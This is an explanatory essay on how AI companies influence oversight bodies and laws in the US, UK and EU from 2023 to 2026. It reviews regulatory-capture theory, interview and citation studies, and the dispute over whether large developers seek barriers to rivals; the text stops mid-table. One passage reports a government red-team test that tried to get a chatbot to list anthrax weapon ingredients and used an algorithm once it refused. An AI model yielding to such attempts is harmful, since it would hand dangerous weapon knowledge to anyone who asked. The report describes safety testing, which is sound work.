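# Industry influence over AI oversight bodies and legislation, 2023 to 2026

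## The oversight bodies, the companies and the meaning of regulatory capture

Since 2023, governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have set up public bodies to test or supervise the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and legislators have written the first laws aimed at the companies that make them. The same companies have lobbied over those laws, paid for election campaigns, exchanged staff with governments and supplied much of the technical knowledge that the new bodies use. Some critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that the industry has shaped public rules to serve its own interests. Others suspect the largest firms of wanting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Less worried observers say AI companies are lobbying and advising governments as any technical industry does.

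### The companies and the overseers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering questions about chemistry. Few organisations can pay for the computing power needed to train a frontier model. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; China has several, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Because the most capable models keep improving, legislators have mostly settled on a fixed threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", and California's 2025 law covers models trained with more than 10^26.

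An oversight body is any public body that tests, monitors or regulates these developers, including bodies that cannot order them to do anything, such as the British and American institutes.

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the government's science department. The institute says its work includes testing leading systems before their public release, advising policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and providing more than £15 million in research grants. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a test in which four specialists tried to get a chatbot to list the ingredients for an anthrax weapon and turned to a custom algorithm when it refused. The institute had more than 100 technical staff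 by 2025. It has no statutory right to see a model or delay a release, so it depends on agreements with the developers.

The US Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute in the same month as the British one, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, this "tiny" division receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Its work also depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Under President Biden, the leading companies volunteered to share details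 of their models, and in September 2026 President Trump asked them to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the pact.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the European AI Office inside its digital department in early 2024. It announced plans for more than 140 staff and pays for the office out of Commission and EU programme funds. The office applies the AI Act to general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes, withdraw it from the European market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 for the start of enforcement.

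### Bills, preemption and lobbying records

A US federal bill starts in the House of Representatives or the Senate, where a committee usually decides whether it goes any further. Most bills never get past committee. If the committee advances the bill, the whole chamber votes, the other chamber must pass the same text, and the president signs or vetoes it. Two-thirds of both chambers can override a veto. In the Senate, opponents can hold up most bills unless 60 of the 100 members vote to end debate, which is one reason legislators like to attach a disputed measure to a budget or defence bill that has to pass. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the American testing centre into law and authorise its funding, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. State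 legislatures follow much the same path, with a governor in the president's place. Because a bill has to pass every stage, a company that opposes it needs to win at only one.

Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state law, and federal agencies sometimes can too. James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) describes one example. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card, alleging that they broke California law. During the case, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that late fees were a form of "interest". Under federal law, that meant Citibank's fees were subject only to the law of South Dakota, where it had placed its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. Preemption may replace fifty weaker state rules with a strong national one, or it may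 remove state rules and put little in their place, so the content of the federal law matters as much as the override.

Public lobbying records can show that a company was active on a bill, but evidence of what it wanted has to come from letters, drafts, leaks or testimony. Companies that lobby the US federal government report every quarter how much they spent, which lobbyists they used, which issues and bills those lobbyists worked on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They do not have to report which side they took, whom they met, what they asked for or how much they spent on each bill. People do not have to register as lobbyists for a client if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of the time they spend working for that client. Election spending is reported under a separate system. In Brussels, lobbying organisations declare their yearly spending in broad bands, and the European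 Commission publishes records of senior officials' meetings. Britain's statutory register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so a developer's own staff do not appear in it.

### What counts as capture

The modern theory of capture dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and that its design and operation mainly benefit that industry. The article is now associated with the phrase "regulatory capture", but it never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

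Stigler began from the fact that the state, unlike a company, can coerce people. An industry can use that power by asking for cash, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products (butter makers would like to suppress margarine) or fixed prices. Cash is often the least attractive option, since new firms arrive to share it. Stigler therefore hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

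The article tests the idea on state weight limits for trucks. By the early 1930s every state had such limits, and the railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, had reason to want them low. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across all 48 states, Stigler found that limits on four-wheel trucks were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (so that trucks threatened the railroads less) and where more roads had a good surface. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The results are consistent with railroad influence, but they also show that farmers and road conditions mattered, so they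 fall short of showing that one industry wrote the rules by itself.

Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson to explain why voters tolerate regulation that favours producers. ProMarket (2021), a magazine published at the University of Chicago, summarises the argument: a compact group of producers finds it easier to organise than a mass of consumers, most of whom have never heard of the rule in question. Stigler also found that politics tends to give small firms more weight within an industry than the market does. When the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%.

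A reply in ProMarket's series for the article's fiftieth anniversary rejects the "rule". It argues that what nearly always matters is whether regulators believe a regulation will do good, so researchers should study where those beliefs come from. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss instead criticised the evidence for capture, finding that people diagnosed it wherever an industry did well. They proposed a tighter definition, under which an industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it repeatedly turns the law or its application away from the public interest and towards its own.

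Anyone who claims that regulation has turned away from the public interest has to define the public interest. Carpenter and Moss allow different definitions, such as the settled wishes of democratic majorities or the calculations of welfare economics, but they insist on one that argument or evidence could overturn. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This approach offers little guidance on frontier AI because the United States has few such statutes.

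Repetition rules out the single concession or the one bad decision. It also makes any verdict on bodies founded in 2023 somewhat provisional.

The requirement to show intent and action matters most, because an industry may gain from a rule by accident, through official error or as a by-product of something that serves everyone. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and inferred that they now valued the limit as a barrier to newcomers. He may have been right, but inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law would have produced the same silence. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard will miss some real cases.

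They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Weak capture makes regulation less beneficial, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rules were scrapped or entirely replaced.

Stigler worried about capture that creates rules to protect incumbents. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies that worry to AI, predicting that the large technology firms will shape the laws meant to restrain them. Dickinson would rather leave most problems to existing law on fraud, contract and injury. Carpenter and Moss are wary of treating suspected capture as a reason to deregulate, because an industry can also capture policy to get fewer rules. In what they call corrosive capture, firms get a rule weakened, left unenforced or taken away from a strict regulator. Preemption can be used for this purpose. They add that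 deregulation by an elected legislature is less likely to be corrosive capture than an agency's retreat from its duties, because voters have had some say in the legislature's decision. That caution matters for AI because many of the fights have been over bills.

A party can gain control of a regulator's decision through information as well as through bribes and job offers. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, by the law professor Wendy Wagner (2010), describes how this happens in US agencies, which must consider everything that anyone submits on a proposed rule. The law sets almost no limit on the volume. A well-funded industry sends technical comments, follow-up memoranda and petitions. Public-interest groups run out of money or expertise and drop out, leaving officials with a lopsided record and threats of lawsuits from one side. Similarly, a village council of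 volunteers might receive a 2,000-page study from a quarry company a week before it votes. The councillors have taken no bribes and may dislike the quarry, but only the company's engineers know what is in the study.

Secrecy has a similar effect, since it makes information harder for outsiders to get. It may be the larger problem with frontier models, because the developer holds the model and decides who sees it. Wagner thinks information capture can happen even when nobody is trying to manipulate the process. Carpenter and Moss's definition would not count the unplanned kind as capture, though its effect on the people it shut out would be much the same.

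Cultural capture shapes officials' outlook. Kwak says officials lean towards people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. For example, a regulator might meet a bank's lawyer who went to the same law school and earns several times as much, and their children may be classmates. The regulator is then readier to believe the lawyer, even though no one has offered anything. Kwak also describes a visit by staff of the new US consumer finance bureau to a large bank in 2010. A bank executive mistook one person in the room for a visitor from the bureau. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but actually worked for the bank's regulator.

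The idea of regulatory capture is old. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission, because it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss note that writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, though it proves only what Olney expected. Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that capture is also hard to prove, because regulatory decisions have too many causes to isolate its effect easily. When an official shares the industry's view, it can be impossible to tell whether personal acquaintance or argument persuaded them.

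### Dates, 2023 to 2026

- November 2023: Britain and the United States announce their AI safety institutes around a summit at Bletchley Park.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a frontier-model safety bill.
- February and June 2025: Britain, then the United States, drops "safety" from its institute's name.
- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
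- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- December 2025: President Trump signs an order against state AI laws, and New York's governor signs the RAISE Act on frontier models.
- June 2026: The House science committee advances the bill to put the US testing centre into law, as Roll Call reports.
- July 2026: The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigns after three months, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.
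- August 2026: The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin under the AI Act.
- September 2026: Trump asks leading AI companies to join the voluntary safety pact.
- October 2026: Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays news of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials.

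## The case that developers are already capturing AI policy

Critics who think AI developers are already capturing policy argue that a few companies choose which questions legislators discuss and hold most of the information needed to answer them. These critics rarely allege bribery. Dickinson considers AI a prime example of a field where capture is most likely, because the technology changes fast, firms know more than their regulators, and a few firms control most of the resources.

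The AI Now Institute, an American research group, describes in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* how quickly the companies changed their position on regulation. In 2023 they voiced safety concerns and called for regulation, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a congressional hearing was "essential". Fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, the California bill, which AI Now says would have placed narrow documentation and review duties on the largest companies. Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-minded developer, first opposed the bill and then gave it hedged support. Most safety work stayed voluntary, and the American and British AI safety institutes developed some of their testing standards with the industry. AI Now concludes that the industry had persuaded government to regulate "in lockstep" with it.

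The change of position has other possible explanations. A company can want a federal law and still object to a particular state bill. AI Now describes the Trump administration attacking regulation from its first day in office, so some executives may have been following politicians instead of leading them. But the administration's attacks can't explain the campaign against SB 1047, which took place before Trump's election.

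### What people close to the process described

American companies don't have to disclose what they ask officials for, so *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews with people who see companies try to influence policy. The 17 anonymous interviews took place in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were American and a few worked in the EU or Britain. The interviewer asked what regulation should achieve and what companies wanted, then showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy.

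Most interviewees feared that capture would produce too little regulation. Congress might pass nothing, or pass a law with weak requirements, an exemption for particular companies, or duties that applied to the businesses using a model but not to the company that built it. Some also worried that rules would serve certain public goals and neglect others. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors.

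Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means influencing which problems reach legislators and which solutions look normal. A company might hold a workshop for officials on the risks of AI and choose which risks to cover. If the workshop focuses on generated text and images, police and military uses may never come up. A company can also publish a safety policy before any law exists, which gives officials something to copy. Interviewees mentioned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, and the voluntary commitments that developers made at the White House in 2023.

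Another method is to keep the discussion technical. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with generals about a battle plan on their own terms. The generals have more statistics and can always produce new ones, so the critic feels beaten from the start.

In thirteen interviews, interviewees named advocacy, which covers private meetings, dinners and briefings, as a channel of industry influence. One expert said elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, so an official who agrees to meet everyone will mostly meet industry lobbyists. Trade associations add to this influence by presenting a position as an industry-wide consensus, even when their largest members have the most say in it.

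Academic capture, the industry's influence over research and researchers, came up in ten interviews. A university laboratory that can't afford to train large models depends on a company's computers, and may drift towards questions that the company finds useful. Companies can also find academics who already agree with them and fund their professorships, or invite them onto advisory boards. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group of people at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and finding that a large percentage had.

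Information management, which usually means withholding facts, came up in nine interviews. OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models, and some companies said they had no information on their data suppliers' labour practices. Companies more readily share examples of responsible use, which make new rules look less necessary.

Status, a form of cultural capture, came up in seven interviews. Executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, and say the people who build AI understand it well enough not to be afraid. Some politicians also like being seen with a famous chief executive. Media capture also came up in seven interviews. Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events with news outlets, and journalists may come to share the outlook of the people they meet at these events. Two interviewees with experience in Congress noted,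 though, that some outlets are extremely hostile to technology companies.

Most interviewees nevertheless did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI reflected capture at the time, and Wei and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it did. The counts cover what interviewees had noticed or recognised from a list, so the 15 mentions of agenda-setting don't measure how often companies attempt it or how often it works. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation and widely agreed only on preventing harm, so they might well have disagreed about which laws counted as captured.

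Wei and colleagues reply that most influence happens in private, that few people work in the field, and that they compared the interviews with news reports, academic research and other public material. That is a fair defence of the method, and the interviewees' accounts are specific enough to make the channels of influence believable. But capture, as the paper defines it, also requires that industry influence produce a policy outcome against the public interest, and in early 2024 there was hardly any American regulation to examine.

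They also warn against premature accusations of capture, partly because companies make them too. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the tactic of alleging capture to stop a regulation that the industry dislikes.

### Do companies bury regulators in evidence?

Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, the flood of technical material that Wagner described in American agencies. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) have since looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They extracted every source that each comment cited and compared types of commenter.

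At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as comments from businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. This suggests that businesses were not using superior evidence to dominate the process. Tran and colleagues found "little support" for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

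This is evidence against a simple version of the capture argument, but it leaves Wagner's worry about sheer volume mostly untested. Tran and colleagues adjusted for comment length and excluded attached reports, which are an obvious way to overload an agency. They also grouped all kinds of businesses together, so the result may not hold for frontier developers. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited about three times as many legal sources as businesses did, which suggests that companies may leave much of the legal argument to them. Companies can also use lobbying, testimony and the press, so they may not need to win through comments.

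### Safety research as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that developers also set the agenda through their safety work. They draw on legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that technology can reduce a company's legal burden by helping it avoid existing laws or influence future ones.

In its 2021 response to the draft EU AI Act, Google wanted regulators to prioritize privacy technologies that would keep Google itself from handling people's data directly. These technologies may have had a real privacy benefit, but as Google then pointed out, they would also make it difficult to give authorities the direct access to datasets that the draft required.

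The argument that developers are influencing future law concerns evaluations, which test what a model can do. Developers have published frameworks promising to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. These promises are useful only if the tests work, and the companies describe the tests as rigorous. But when governments consider binding rules, the same companies stress how young the science is. OpenAI called evaluation practices "nascent" in 2023 and suggested that government help them mature. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the company's response to SB 1047 that this nascency "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

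Governments and universities then do more research on evaluations, some of it with money from developers. Yew and Judge think this research makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific, and so makes a binding law seem less urgent. Officials may also start to repeat the companies' descriptions of their own methods. Documents from the European Parliament's archive service said that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model on a written set of principles, "ensures" that the model follows them, which no training method can guarantee.

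The companies' two statements about testing are easier to reconcile than Yew and Judge suggest. A test may be good enough to guide a company's own policy, which the company can revise quickly, but still be too unreliable to write into a statute. Anthropic also eventually said that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, which a company determined to keep everything voluntary would be unlikely to conclude.

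Yew and Judge argue that a safety technique can protect people and hold off regulation at the same time. They don't claim that such techniques are useless or that companies are always insincere about them. The examples support their argument, but they can't show whether Amodei was giving honest advice about an immature science or trying to delay regulation. A legislator who took the advice would have written the same weaker law in either case.

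### Counting capture in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much less cautious than Wei and colleagues. They describe companies and governments as jointly capturing regulation and say policymakers should treat this as an emergency.

Researchers drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture from earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, and from ten months of weekly discussions about AI news. Two team members separately read each of 100 news articles, marked the mechanisms they saw and settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances. The two most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and what the researchers call "elusion of law".

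Birhane and colleagues also call the first of these "narrative capture". It includes publicity campaigns, exaggerated claims about technology, playing down harms, and officials who adopt the industry's view of an issue and dismiss other views. The team separately recorded arguments used to justify such conduct, and 49 of the articles contained at least one. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Elusion of law covers breaking existing laws or stretching their meaning, mainly on copyright, privacy, competition and labour. For example, one company made users either pay or consent to the processing of their personal data, which the team considered a misreading of privacy law.

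The figure of 249 is a poor guide to how common capture is. The researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they dealt with regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, when disputes were especially likely. The Reuters headlines also had to contain a word such as "antitrust" or "regulation", or a name such as Google or Musk. The researchers found lobbying in 40% of the collected articles and 3% of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door in 24% and 5%.

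Birhane and colleagues used the first group to check their list and the second to do the counting, and they acknowledge that sampling bias may have affected the results. They also say the study doesn't measure the extent of capture or link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. In their defence, a news agency will miss most private lobbying, so 3% may be far too low. But given these limits, the study doesn't seem to support the word "emergency".

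In the Reuters sample, 64 of 75 articles still contained at least one mechanism, but that high proportion depends on some very broad definitions. "Lobbying" includes any communication meant to influence an official's decision, and "playing victim" includes industry representatives complaining about unfair rules, even when the complaints are true. Much of what these definitions cover is ordinary advocacy. Birhane and colleagues did not count the claim that regulation stifles innovation as a mechanism in itself, but they treat it as a way of rationalising capture. Some regulations do stifle innovation, and analysing the rhetoric in news articles can't show which ones.

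Applying the list also took a lot of judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles, and in 35 they had none in common. One reader, for instance, labelled a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the German government. The team dropped that label and restricted the category to explicit threats. The discussions clearly removed some mistakes, but everyone in them belonged to the same project.

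Elusion of law may not count as capture, because a company that breaks a copyright law hasn't changed it. The best argument for counting it is that a law nobody enforces eventually stops working as a law. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that authorities had let technology companies break some rules for as long as ten years, and gave the example of racially targeted housing adverts on Facebook. Non-enforcement can be corrosive capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, but only if the industry helped to bring it about, and the interviewee attributed it to the authorities' lack of understanding and capacity.

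Birhane and colleagues have a better answer to the charge that they counted ordinary advocacy, which is that the public arguments usually appeared alongside other conduct. For each mechanism that concerned public debate, there was an average of 1.2 mechanisms of another kind. Complaints about red tape appeared with lobbying in six articles and with private meetings in six. This suggests that companies often combine publicity with direct pressure on officials. To show that the pressure worked, researchers would have to compare what a company requested with what the government did, and rule out that officials had wanted to do it anyway.

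## The case that large developers want regulation that shuts out rivals

Most interviewees in Wei and colleagues' study feared that companies would get too little regulation. Some investors, free-market economists and developers of open models have the opposite worry. They suspect that large AI companies' calls for safety rules are themselves attempts at regulatory capture, because the rules would hurt smaller competitors more than the large companies.

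### How a company can profit from a rule that costs it money

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to write a safety plan, hire an auditor and keep records, at a cost of $5 million a year regardless of the developer's size. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a company with $20 million would spend 25%, which may be more than its profit. Economists call such a cost a barrier to entry because it also discourages people from starting companies.

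The large company may even profit from the rule. If five of these small rivals close, their customers have $100 million a year to spend elsewhere. If the large company wins a fifth of that and keeps 30 cents of each dollar as profit, it gains $6 million, which is $1 million more than it spent on compliance. The large company has this advantage only because the compliance cost is fixed. If the cost rose in proportion to revenue, both companies would pay the same share of their revenue.

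Licensing can be a higher barrier, because a product is illegal until its developer shows that it meets the standard. A newcomer has to pay for the evidence before it can sell anything. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), a law paper, argues that many would-be developers could never overcome this barrier. But older companies can benefit from an approval system without lobbying for it. *Certified Safe* (2024) points out that companies with many products are likely to get quicker decisions and to need less evidence. An advantage for large developers therefore does not by itself show capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, which requires intent.

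The economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists" explains how a self-serving rule can win public support. Baptists argue publicly for a ban on alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers want the ban because they profit when it removes their legal competitors. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm funds AI startups, applied the theory to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast chief executives who call for regulation as bootleggers who want a government-protected cartel that startups and open-source developers couldn't challenge.

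An essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes competition strong enough to give large developers good reason to want protection from rivals. According to the essay, quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. But the essay doesn't identify an AI law that a developer obtained for that purpose, and a motive is weak evidence when almost every company in a competitive market has one.

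Developers of open models have a more specific complaint. They publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training, so that anyone can download and alter it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in October 2023 of lobbying for regulatory capture. Some safety duties are easy to meet for a company that runs its model on its own computers but impossible for one that has published the weights. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that open developers often can't monitor how people use their models or stop users from removing the safeguards. They also can't recall a downloaded model. A duty to do any of these things could shut them out without mentioning open models. Such a duty could also be a reasonable response to a real danger, so its effect on open developers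 doesn't show why someone proposed it.

### What Altman asked the Senate for

The accusation that large developers want regulation that shuts out rivals became common after Sam Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI work above a certain scale and could revoke those licences. He also wanted tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself and escaping, and audits by independent experts.

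In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capability. Registration could be a much lower barrier than licensing, since it might only require developers to tell the government that a model exists. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, who praised Altman as "night and day compared to other CEOs".

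Altman repeatedly asked senators to spare smaller companies. Regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google", he said, and he warned against burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. He suggested deciding which models to regulate by the amount of computing power used to train them or, preferably, by what they could do. He said the licensing scheme was meant for much more powerful future systems, not the models of 2023. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also favoured an agency, agreed with Altman but also warned of regulatory capture, fearing rules that achieved little except to "keep out the little players".

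These remarks fit a plan to hold off serious competitors better than a plan to crush small startups, because a company about to catch up with OpenAI would have needed a licence, while a company with a small model posed little threat to it. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that concentration in the industry had benefits as well as dangers, since there would be fewer companies to watch closely. That would make a regulator's job easier, but it would also benefit a company that expects to be one of those companies.

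Not all large companies wanted the agency. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred to build on existing regulators and to regulate particular uses of AI. Fortune (2025) reports that by May 2025 Altman was telling senators that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". A company counting on licences to protect its position would have had reason to keep asking for them. OpenAI may have decided that licensing would hurt it more than help it, or Altman may have adapted to a new administration, but the public testimony doesn't show which.

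### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

The new administration had already made the argument about barriers. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent (quoted in Harrison, 2025).

On 14 October that year, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. In the same post, Sacks called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s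 AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Anthropic's chief executive gave a fuller answer a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He said the company preferred a national standard but had backed California's SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic said it had proposed an early version of that exemption. Its own revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so the law would apply to it. Amodei added that harming startups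 would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

The exemption is the stronger part of this defence. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the hypothetical $5 million compliance cost would be only 1% of revenue, which is unlikely to drive it out of business. The argument about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could want to help startups that pay to build on its model while holding back those that train competing models and may take some of its revenue.

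In his post, Sacks did not name any startup that a state law had harmed. His claim about responsibility also seems exaggerated, since R Street counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills introduced in state legislatures in a single year. Anthropic did help shape SB 53, but it says it helped narrow the law's reach.

A similar argument broke out over open models in July 2026, when twenty-five companies signed a letter to policymakers titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* and Anthropic did not. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* describes several days of accusations that the company was quietly lobbying to restrict downloadable models, including those of Chinese competitors. Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The missing signature is poor evidence of lobbying, but Amodei's denial does not rule out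 that the company wanted restrictions short of a ban.

### Concentration without a scheme

Rules can concentrate an industry even when their proponents mean well. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which argues for regulating the most capable models, warned that licensing could centralise power in the companies that held licences. It recommended pairing such rules with powers to stop abuses of market dominance, and with government support for wide access to low-risk systems.

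The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that restricting who may build powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open models, concentrates power in a few companies and makes society more fragile, because one flaw in a model can affect the thousands of products that depend on it. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse and accidents. Supporters of restriction reply that each additional developer adds another chance of a catastrophic mistake. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much harm one careless developer could do before defences worked, which has nothing to do with any company's motives.

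Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) notes the broad support for AI safety rules among researchers, politicians and the public, and argues that the field has "enormous potential" for capture. It defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. The word "unjustly" makes capture harder to prove, because if a company closes when it can't afford a test that protects the public, its surviving competitors gain, but not necessarily unjustly. Metcalf's argument is a reason for caution in writing safety laws, but it concerns the potential for capture and can't establish that a particular law is captured.

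Ball, a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, reaches a similar conclusion through public choice economics, which treats regulators, politicians and lobbyists as people with interests of their own. Ball accepts that information capture is a risk, but thinks technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Ball worries more about other groups that could lose business to AI, such as doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies. In Ball's view, a central regulator would give them one place to lobby for limits on AI, such as a rule that a licensed professional must check an AI system's work. Ball wants legislatures to settle such conflicts openly instead of leaving them to an agency that is supposed to be technical.

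Ball proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete, so lobbyists would have no single target. But they might compete by being lenient, which Ball tries to prevent through government oversight. Protection from lawsuits could also become a barrier to smaller developers if only large ones could afford certification.

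### Exemptions and corporate opposition

Defenders of regulation can point to exemptions for small companies, like the one in SB 53. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued more broadly in 2023 that not every safety rule amounts to capture and that challengers were also asking governments to intervene. Exempting small companies is also politically useful, as the oil refiners Stigler studied had found.

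Ball warns, however, that a threshold set to cover today's most capable models will cover many more as the technology gets cheaper, including those of companies that can't afford to comply. Thresholds based on computing power can also miss models they should cover. Ball says this happened with early "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability in later stages of training. He would regulate the largest companies instead of individual models. A revenue threshold partly does this, because it exempts small companies however capable their models are.

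The behaviour of large companies is a bigger problem for the theory. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, even though the bill's critics said it would entrench them. If the companies had expected the bill to protect them from competitors, they would have had a strong reason to support it. Their opposition doesn't rule out the theory, since a company can want a licence that keeps others out and still fight a law that exposes it to lawsuits. But it means that a company's support for "regulation" in general is very weak evidence of what it wants.

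### What the theory predicts

A bill's separate clauses offer a better test, because they affect large and small developers differently. A large developer seeking protection from competitors should take roughly these positions:

| Clause | Expected position |
|---|---|
| Licence or approval before release | Support, especially if its existing models are already approved |
| Exemption for small companies | Oppose it, or keep the threshold low |
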